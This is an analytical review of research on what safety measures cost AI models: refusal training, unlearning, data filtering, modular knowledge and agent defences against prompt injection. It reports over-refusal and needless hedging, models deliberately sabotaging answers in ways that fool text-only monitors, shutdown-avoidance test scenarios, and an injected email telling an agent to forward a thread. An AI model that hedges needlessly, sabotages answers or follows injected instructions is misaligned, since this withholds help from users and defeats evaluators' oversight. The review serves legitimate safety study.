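In the work on reasoning models, safety training caused large losses on some of the easiest tasks to grade, and well-known benchmarks detected those losses. This counts against both the concentration and the invisibility claims. But developers also use easily graded tasks to reduce the tax. SAVeR² protects reasoning by rewarding correct answers, so a developer could reduce the measured tax to zero without finding out whether the model's advice had become worse.

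### Small losses from alignment pretraining

Some safety measures worsen answers much less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and most of the benefit survived later training.

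After that later training, the standard model averaged 49% on seven capability benchmarks, and three versions with the added documents averaged 45% to 47%. Tice and colleagues call the effect on capabilities marginal, but some individual scores changed more than the average. The version whose training included the documents throughout lost 11 points each on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Two versions whose training included them only near the end lost just 2 points on ARC Easy and gained slightly in mathematics, but lost 6 points on MMLU.

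The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The developers of the underlying dataset had also tuned it on several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores. The results are good evidence that a large improvement in alignment scores doesn't require a collapse in general ability. They provide little evidence about advice or research ideas, which none of the seven benchmarks covers.

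### A security model with its refusals removed

Another way to look for damage is to compare a finished model with a variant that refuses less. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this for defensive security work, using Google's Gemma 4 31B and a public variant with weakened refusal behaviour. Both versions usually gave usable answers when asked to find or classify a vulnerability. The standard version was often better at these simpler diagnoses, especially when the prompt used neutral wording.

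The variant did much better at repairing vulnerable Java code. Li and colleagues judged 67.8% of its patches usable, and 32.8% of all its patches compiled (the repaired program could be built), compared with 29.9% and 9.0% for the standard version. Among usable patches alone, 48% of the variant's compiled, compared with 30% of the standard version's. If the standard version's usable patches had compiled as often as the variant's, 14.5% of all its patches would have compiled. So about 18 of the 24 percentage points between the two compile rates come from the standard version producing fewer usable patches, and the other 5 or 6 come from its usable patches compiling less often.

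The standard version's lead in diagnosis shrank or disappeared when prompts mentioned authorisation or used more security terms, even though the code and the task were the same. This suggests that a safety measure can lower the quality of an answer for the same superficial reasons that cause over-refusal.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of refusal training, because removing refusals may change other behaviour too. A patch may also compile without fixing the vulnerability. Still, the study separates answer quality from willingness to answer, which counting refusals can't do. Its mixed results don't fit a uniform loss of quality or no loss at all.

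### Playing villains

Fiction is harder to grade than a patch. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), leading models played 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. To grade the performances, other language models listed departures from each character's description and deducted points for them. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

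The models often replaced manipulation with open hostility. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him openly, and he responded with physical threats. A novelist who asked for this scene would get a complete one with no sign of refusal, but the villain would be much duller.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They point out that Claude models rank near the top for general conversation but in the middle or lower half as villains. But they didn't compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so the cause is unproven. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than any Claude model. The penalties for individual traits don't fit the explanation neatly either. Models lost more points, on average, when playing loyal paragons (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Subtle manipulation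 may be hard to write regardless of how a model is trained.

The rankings give some support to the invisibility claim. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but only tenth on Arena, a leaderboard of general chat ability. A developer who relied on that leaderboard would not notice a weakness in playing villains, whatever its cause.

### Answers that all sound alike

A model's answers can also become less varied even when each one is still good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 real questions with many possible answers, such as requests for stories or ideas. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) reports that the team tested more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave very similar answers.

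A single user can hardly detect this loss. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time and gets a river may be happy with it, without knowing that many other people got the river too. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time wouldn't detect the loss either.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks when Olmo 3 models lose variety in their answers, which is possible because the developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. The chat version lost 38% of the original variety when it learned from example answers, 23% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 5% during reinforcement learning. A reasoning version trained with the same methods in the same order lost 62% in the first stage, where its examples came from only two other models. The researchers therefore link the timing of the loss to the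 training data more than to the method.

Some of the missing variety was wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in variety remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone. The trained models' stories were more alike, with 16 attempts at the same prompt amounting to about 2.6 distinct stories instead of 6.9, but an AI judge preferred them to the original model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

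Much of the sameness may come from the original model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a Llama model on 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors, including one that compared time to a sandwich. Asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its attempts. It learned the sandwich comparison only after the researchers repeated that example five to seven times. Prompting alone could also make a model converge on favourite answers.

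These results make safety training an unlikely main cause, but they don't rule out a contribution. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that the few earlier studies of creative writing usually compared an original model with one finished version. Comparing the model after every training stage doesn't isolate the effect of safety training either, because safety examples are mixed with ordinary ones. The stage that narrows story writing most also varies by model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that it was training on example answers for a 7-billion-parameter model and training on preference pairs for a 13-billion-parameter one. None of these studies trained the same model with and without its safety examples, which would be a direct test.

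### Hedging in advice

Advice can lose value when a model won't commit to an answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental-health questions and found that 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional. The share was 95% when a patient or caregiver asked and 66% when a clinician asked about the same case. The models adapted to the user, but clinicians who asked about therapy or medication still got this recommendation more than half the time.

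The recommendation is often right for patients. It may even help a clinician who needs a specialist, though it adds little for a psychiatrist who wants to compare two drugs. Counting recommendations doesn't separate these cases.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* that excessive caution can be dangerous for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because it may encourage repeated checking and unnecessary medical visits. They tested three chatbots on only 21 questions, and one author labelled the answers. A second person labelled ten of the answers, and agreed with the first barely more than chance would predict on which were balanced, and no more than chance on which encouraged "what if" worries. The experiment is too small to show how common the problem is, but the disagreement illustrates why such losses in answer quality are hard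 to grade.

Neither study compares models before and after safety training, so the cause of the hedging is unproven. Other kinds of training can produce it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an AI judge's preferences to train an image-describing model to make fewer false claims. On one test, the model's uses of "seems to be" and similar phrases rose from 82 to 315, though some of that caution may have been justified.

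Hedging can reduce the quality of answers, whatever its source. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that two models' response scores fell by about 26% when researchers instructed them to use words like "may" and "might", although the instruction did not limit length or detail.

A hedge doesn't necessarily make an answer safer either. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes models that opened with a warning or a suggestion to see an eating-disorder specialist and then gave specific dietary advice that was often unsafe. When the advice is unsafe, the user has to read a disclaimer that doesn't prevent the harm.

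Researchers could measure hedging more directly with the scale in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which is applied to answers to harmless requests. A direct answer scores 0, an answer with a single unnecessary caveat scores 1, and an answer to an easier or safer version of the question scores 4. Scoring the same model before and after safety training would help show whether the training caused the hedging.

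### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The most worrying possibility is that the model sabotages its answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models do this with harmful requests. Instead of refusing, they give answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors or would not work in practice. The tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family, with no apparent cause, though more capable models were better at giving such answers. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 also weakened answers, but the company added it deliberately.

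A wrong answer to a harmful request may be a good outcome, since it wastes an attacker's time, but it also misleads evaluators. *Strategic Dishonesty* found that these answers fooled every tested monitor that checked only the text, though simple detectors that used the model's internal activity could identify them reliably.

A sabotaged answer, like a plan with an undisclosed gap, could harm a legitimate researcher more than a refusal would. Models already refuse legitimate requests that they mistake for harmful ones, and they could plausibly sabotage answers to legitimate requests for the same reason.

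There is no direct evidence that safety training worsens the answers a model does give, because Panfilov and colleagues studied harmful requests. The nearest evidence is the lower quality of the standard Gemma model's security patches, but ordinary errors or interference from safety training would explain the difference equally well. Researchers could test this by running the internal detectors on legitimate requests that sound dangerous and have known answers, then checking whether they flag errors more often than on similar requests with harmless wording.

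## What else does a model lose when dangerous knowledge is removed?

Unlearning and data filtering are meant to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, while refusal training and classifiers are meant only to keep that knowledge out of its answers. With unlearning and data filtering, the model can also lose harmless knowledge, mostly in subjects close to the dangerous one. A quiz on the affected subject easily detects this loss, but an average over many subjects can hide it. The main studies have not tested open-ended work that draws on the removed facts, such as designing a vaccine.

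### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a finished model and a forget set, a collection of texts containing the knowledge to remove. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the model predicts a text better, while gradient ascent changes them so that it predicts the forget set worse:

new weights = old weights + step size × (gradient of the error on the forget set)

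This formula does not protect other knowledge, so many methods add a retain set of texts that the model should handle as well as it did before.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method of this kind called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

1. The researchers choose one layer and draw a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
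2. They feed the model text from the forget set and train it to produce activations close to c × u at that layer, where c is a large number.
3. They feed it text from the retain set and train it to keep the activations that the original model had.

Training minimises the sum of two errors, averaged over the words in each text:

total = ‖activations on forget text − c × u‖² + α × ‖activations on retain text − original activations‖²

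where α sets how strongly the method protects the retain set.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and a sentence about engineering a virus produced (1, 2) before unlearning. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 50, RMU trains the model to produce (30, 40) instead. The later layers have never learned to process such large values, so the model can no longer use its knowledge of the subject. When Li and colleagues attacked one unlearned model to make it answer a dangerous question, it produced gibberish.

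### Why nearby knowledge changes too

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so it harms knowledge of facts whose gradients resemble the forget set's, whereas safety training harms skills whose gradients conflict with its own. In a model with two weights and a forget gradient of (3, 4), each step of gradient ascent raises the error on the forget set by 25 times the step size, since 3² + 4² = 25. The error on a related fact with a gradient of (2, 1) rises by 10 times the step size, since 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is 40% of the increase on the forget set. The error on an unrelated fact with a gradient of (4, −3) doesn't change, since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

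Related facts tend to have similar gradients because the model uses some of the same weights for them. For example, a paper on making a virus more infectious and a textbook chapter on antiviral drugs both involve how a virus enters a cell. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* uses this idea to find internal patterns that many texts share and remove them from the calculation of the weight updates, so that unlearning affects only what is specific to the target.

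RMU protects only the knowledge that its retain set covers. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. They had also collected general biology papers, which should have protected more of the knowledge related to the forget set. But RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model the unlearned material again. A developer who adds texts on related subjects to the retain set may therefore preserve the dangerous knowledge too.

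### The usual test counts some losses as successes

Researchers usually judge unlearning with two multiple-choice tests, WMDP and MMLU. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released with RMU, has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. MMLU tests general knowledge. A method does well if the WMDP score falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the MMLU average stays about the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares methods this way and uses Wikitext as the retain set.

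Under this test, every drop in WMDP score counts as a success, but legitimate researchers need some of the knowledge WMDP covers. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. One question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would want a model that can answer it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits of viral vector research but judge that the general public has little use for the details. That may be right as policy, but the gene therapist's loss is still scored as a success.

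"The WMDP Benchmark" includes chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge, but its unlearning experiments leave chemistry out because the researchers were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

### A stable average with virology near chance

The original results show how much an MMLU average can hide. The table gives scores for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after RMU, and for the larger Yi-34B before and after CUT, the version of RMU in the paper's first release.

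| Test | Zephyr-7B before | After RMU | Yi-34B before | After CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7% | 31.2% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost 1 point on MMLU as a whole, but its virology score fell almost to the level of guessing. In computer security, it lost half of its lead over guessing. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, these two losses lower the average by only

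(26.5 + 20.0) / 57 ≈ 0.8 points

Each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain. But drops this large in the two subjects closest to the targets are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The damage to Yi-34B was wider. Its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 52.0% in college computer science and from 88.2% to 81.9% in college biology. The four subjects together explain less than half of the 3.9-point fall in the average, so other subjects must have lost accuracy too. A summary from the Center for AI Safety, also called *The WMDP Benchmark*, described MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched". That fairly describes Zephyr-7B's average, but the model would have been close to useless to a virology student.

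Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much" and that it removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They also tested the method on subjects unrelated to weapons. When they unlearned international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its MMLU average fell by only 4.1 points. Jurisprudence questions are neither dangerous nor especially hard to grade, so the score fell because the subject is close to the ones being unlearned.

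Multiple-choice tests can also miss a collapse in a model's ability to hold a conversation. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, a serious loss that still left most of its knowledge in place. But its score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades written answers over several turns, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.23.

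### How far the damage spreads

MMLU's subjects give only a rough idea of how close two pieces of knowledge are. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured closeness more directly. They converted passages from Wikipedia into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a clustering program sorted the passages into ten groups with similar content. From each group they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, which gave them 100 forget sets in all. They then unlearned each one separately and measured the effect on three layers of knowledge:

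- **the target**, the passages in the forget set;
- **the same domain**, other passages from the same group;
- **distant domains**, passages from the other nine groups.

They mainly measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They tested gradient ascent and two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In every combination, perplexity rose most on the target, less in the same domain and least in distant domains. Gradient ascent did by far the most damage, raising perplexity on the target almost 13-fold on Qwen, while the two gentler methods raised it by 5% to 65% across both models.

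Higher perplexity doesn't always mean the model knows less, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and gave them to the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent.

| Layer | Perplexity after unlearning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.97 times as high | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 times as high | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
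| Distant domains | 2.31 times as high | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The 9.3-point loss is intended, and the other two are side effects. The model lost 3.6 points on other knowledge in the same domain and 2.9 points on knowledge in distant domains, a surprisingly small difference that might not hold up in a larger test. Because most of what a model knows is distant from any one target, the smaller loss in distant domains could matter more in total.

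This pattern differs from the one in the WMDP experiments, where RMU preserved most MMLU performance but nearly eliminated performance on virology. The results probably differ because gradient ascent has no retain set to limit damage to distant subjects, while RMU protects general text and concentrates the loss on whatever resembles the forget set.

The question-answering check covers only one model with 8 billion parameters and one method, and Su and colleagues say that it doesn't validate perplexity in general. They didn't test RMU, and their forget sets came from Wikipedia, so the results provide no specific evidence about hazardous biology. They do cite earlier work with a similar lesson, in which scores on standard benchmarks stayed high after unlearning had badly damaged other knowledge.

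### Predicting the damage beforehand

The damage varied between forget sets even when Su and colleagues used the same method and settings, so they propose an audit before unlearning begins. A developer would list the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, then estimate how much the removal would harm the rest. They express the harm as a ratio:

damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on the knowledge to keep) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

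If perplexity rises fourfold on the forget set and twofold on the knowledge the model should keep, the ratio is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. A ratio of 0 means unlearning affected only the forget set, and a ratio of 1 means it harmed both equally.

The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. The most useful feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets. Greater distance predicted less damage, which fits the explanation that nearby facts share weights.

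It is less clear how well the audit works. Su and colleagues report that, for UNDIAL, the predicted and actual rankings of damage correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 on both models. But a later comparison gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on the Llama model, under what they describe as the same test. If the lower figure is right, the audit could still help a developer decide which forget sets to examine first, but it couldn't replace testing afterwards.

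The audit would take few enough resources to run on many subjects, including ones that no benchmark covers. A developer worried about vaccine research could enter a few hundred papers on vaccine design as knowledge to keep. The audit would then estimate how well the model predicts those papers, but not whether it would give worse advice about a vaccine.

### More selective unlearning

Recent unlearning methods cause less collateral damage than earlier ones. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents one called LOCUS. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, then swaps activations between the two to find which parts of the model the hazardous answer depends on. It changes only those parts, and it removes from each change whatever would affect how the model processes a separate set of general texts.

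On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent reached a similar WMDP score, 39.8%, but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Adding a retain set to gradient ascent raised this figure to 91.2% but removed slightly less of the dangerous knowledge.

Removing more hazardous knowledge lowered general performance more. In a separate test, Das and Roy let the method change 5% of the model's weights instead of 1%. The WMDP score fell by another 2.4 points, but the share of general performance the model kept fell from 96.1% to 91.8%. They also found that the internal patterns behind hazardous and useful knowledge overlap, so they could only partly separate the two.

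Das and Roy measured general performance mostly with broad benchmarks, including MMLU. The 4.2% loss is an average, so it could reflect a slight loss in every subject or a near-total loss in virology.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous facts, so developers don't have to separate them from related facts after training. But the filter can also remove harmless documents.

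In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in the higher-quality text used in a final phase. A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many of them.

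Most of what the strict filter removed was probably harmless. A looser version removed flagged documents only if the classifier gave them at least a 50% chance of containing the unwanted knowledge, and this took out 0.94% of the main training data. By the classifier's estimates, then, about 89% of the documents that the strict filter removed were more likely harmless than not. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this to avoid missing dangerous documents.

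Even so, the measured losses were small:

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biosecurity, without seeing the options together | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The WMDP rows use subsets of questions that are harder to guess, because on the full biosecurity test a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. Nearly all of the milder filter's apparent gain in the general average comes from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have made the model that much better at this. Scores probably vary by several points between training runs for other reasons, so the 1.7-point fall on MMLU under the strict filter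 is weak evidence of a loss.

The study is less reassuring about nearby subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models kept harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because both overlap heavily with WMDP. That exclusion makes sense in a test of what the filter was supposed to leave alone, but virology was the subject in which accuracy fell to chance after RMU. The overall MMLU score includes virology, but at too small a weight to show much. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could affect the models in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

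Filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, but models treated with circuit breaking did not. Circuit breaking, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on harmless text.

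A legitimate virologist who pastes a paper into the chat could get useful help from a filtered model, but might get very little from one whose activations are scrambled whenever virology comes up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. However, an attacker who has the papers could get the same help from a filtered model.

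Filtering also lasts longer than unlearning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Scientists who download such a model would find it equally hard to restore the missing knowledge.

### Knowledge in removable modules

A filtered model has the same gaps for everyone, so a developer who wants to serve both the public and vetted virologists has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method meant to serve both groups from a single training run. GRAM came out of a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic.

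For each dual-use subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer. Training on general text updates the model's shared weights as usual. Training on virology uses both the shared weights and the virology module but mainly updates the module, so virology knowledge collects there. A developer can later switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In the main experiment, about half of the specialist batches also updated the shared weights, which helped the model learn the subject but made the separation less strict. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, however, describes the shared weights as frozen during specialist training.

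That experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four switches give 16 possible versions of the model. Roland and colleagues compared them with models trained on filtered data, using a measure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = share of ordinary training needed to predict a type of text equally well

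A ratio of 1 means that the model does as well as an ordinary one, and 0.6 means that it does as well as an ordinary one stopped 60% of the way through training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the specialist topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on general stories, while filtering scored 0.96 on both. The 800-million-parameter model also came close to filtering on both kept and removed subjects.

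GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. Filtering left many unlabelled virology papers in the general data, and its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's ratio was probably lower because its virology module had already begun to specialise and took up much of the unlabelled virology. This could matter in practice because nobody can label a frontier model's training data perfectly.

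Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtering and GRAM both removed more knowledge of the unwanted subjects, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and the loss on other subjects stayed small. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more facts specific to a field. If so, a legitimate virologist without access to the module would also lose more as models grow.

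The most direct evidence of what kind of knowledge is lost comes from an analysis of individual tokens. When the researchers switched a module off, most of the added error fell on a small number of subject-specific terms. Errors in a few terms can still matter a great deal, since a treatment plan that names the wrong drug is wrong even if the rest reads well.

These results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. The team has not checked whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some dual-use skills may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

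### Subtle losses or adjacent ones?

The measured losses are mostly in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Virology scores fell when researchers removed knowledge of biological threats from models, and jurisprudence scores fell when they removed knowledge of law. Both tests have answer keys and are about as easy to grade as any in the field. The results support a limited version of the invisibility claim, because an average can hide a near-total loss in one subject. They don't directly support the concentration claim, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because the studies included almost no hard-to-grade tasks.

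There is a plausible reason why such tasks could suffer more. A quiz question usually depends on one fact, while a research plan may depend on many. Suppose a plan needs ten facts, and removing dangerous knowledge lowers the model's chance of getting each one right from 95% to 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right falls from

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% to 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A 5-point loss on a quiz would then become a 25-point loss on the plan.

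The loss would also be harder to spot. A doctor might describe a patient's symptoms and ask which illnesses to consider. If the model has lost its knowledge of a rare infection because the pathogen is also a potential weapon, it may leave the infection off the list. The rest of the list could be excellent, and the answer would come with no notice, unlike a diverted request to Fable 5.

Vaccine design may also depend on the removed knowledge, such as how a virus evades the immune system or which mutations help it spread. Gene therapy relies on viral vectors, a topic classed as hazardous in WMDP. A security analyst may fail to recognise an intrusion if knowledge of the attack has been removed from the model helping them.

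However, a missing fact doesn't have to ruin a plan if an expert checks the plan or the model can look the fact up. The open-book results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a filtered model could make good use of a search tool. But someone has to know what to look for, and a doctor who has never thought of the rare infection is unlikely to give the model a paper about it.

The existing models are poorly suited to settling this. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models that can be compared cleanly, but these have only 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. Neither would be much use to a doctor or a vaccine researcher, so comparing their advice would reveal little about what a capable model would lose through filtering.

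### What leading models use

No developer is publicly known to have used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a leading deployed model. Anthropic says companies currently limit access to such knowledge with classifiers and refusal training. The losses from RMU and gradient ascent were found in research models, so they suggest what might happen if developers adopted these methods but can't explain complaints about today's chatbots.

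Data filtering may already affect deployed models. O'Brien and colleagues list several frontier developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data by August 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. If one of these models gives a poor answer about a virus, a user can't tell whether its developer removed the relevant papers or the model never learned them well.

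## What does a model lose when it is shown less?

Context gating limits what a model can see or use during a task, such as documents, tools or facts about the user, without removing what the model already knows. Researchers have studied it most in agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. The strictest forms make an agent fail at tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. Many of those tasks are easy to grade, though, and gating should do very little harm to performance on some subtle tasks.

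### Why developers limit what an agent sees

An agent that reads email or web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent was only meant to read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the whole thread to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as text in the same conversation, so it may follow instructions from both.

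One defence is least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then wants a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. A phone app can ask for its permissions once because its developer knows what the app does, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks it to do each time.

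Another defence is information-flow control, which labels data by its source. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a bank balance might carry the label "secret" and a web page the label "untrusted". Anything the system derives from labelled data inherits the label, and the system blocks certain uses of it, such as emailing a secret balance to an outsider.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

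CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these ideas by using two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and send Julie a summary.

1. The first model, the planner, sees only the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes, which the planner never sees.
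3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't call tools or change the program.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels on the data against a security policy, such as a rule about who may see the notes.

An instruction in the notes to email them to a stranger might spoil the summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger. *SPA* (2026) attributes this protection to the planner never observing the values the program produces. Text in the notes can still influence which of the planner's prewritten branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one.

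The planner also has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) got reasonable results only after adding a full description of every tool's output format. They consider this a modest, one-time job. That is probably right for a calendar with fixed fields, but describing the format of a folder of letters would be much harder.

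### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with a set of attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) and blocked all 629 attacks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent keep alternating between reading and acting, completed 59 (61%). Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without CaMeL, four recent models completed 73% to 89% of the tasks and a fifth, much smaller model completed 23%.

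The two teams used different setups, so the difference between their results doesn't reliably measure how much a model loses under CaMeL. *SecureClaw* also ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest.

They made a cleaner comparison on AssetOpsBench, where teams of agents carry out professional tasks with several steps. CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 points, but the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only 13.4. The other three therefore lost an average of

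(5 × 21.6 − 2 × 13.4) / 3 ≈ 27 points

This suggests the performance loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But the researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured only the loss from separating planning from reading. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There are only 16 of these tasks, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

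In return, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2% in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent read text and passed it to another agent as an instruction. Preventing this lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

### "Do what the email asks"

Suppose a user tells an agent to read an email from the landlord and do what it asks. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do, while CaMeL's planner must write every step before seeing the email. It could prepare a branch for each likely request, such as a payment, a signed form or a date for the plumber's visit, but the landlord may ask for something else. Letting the agent follow any request in an email would defeat the protection, because it would then follow an attacker's requests too. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs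 Can Use Computers Too*, call this a fundamental limitation of such designs.

The problem also affects requests that seem complete. In another example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarising issue 745 discovers that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. A good assistant would do the same. But the agent has changed its plan because of something it read, which is also how a prompt injection works.

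Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested this kind of work directly with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

| Protection | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
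|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 53.3% | 37.8% |
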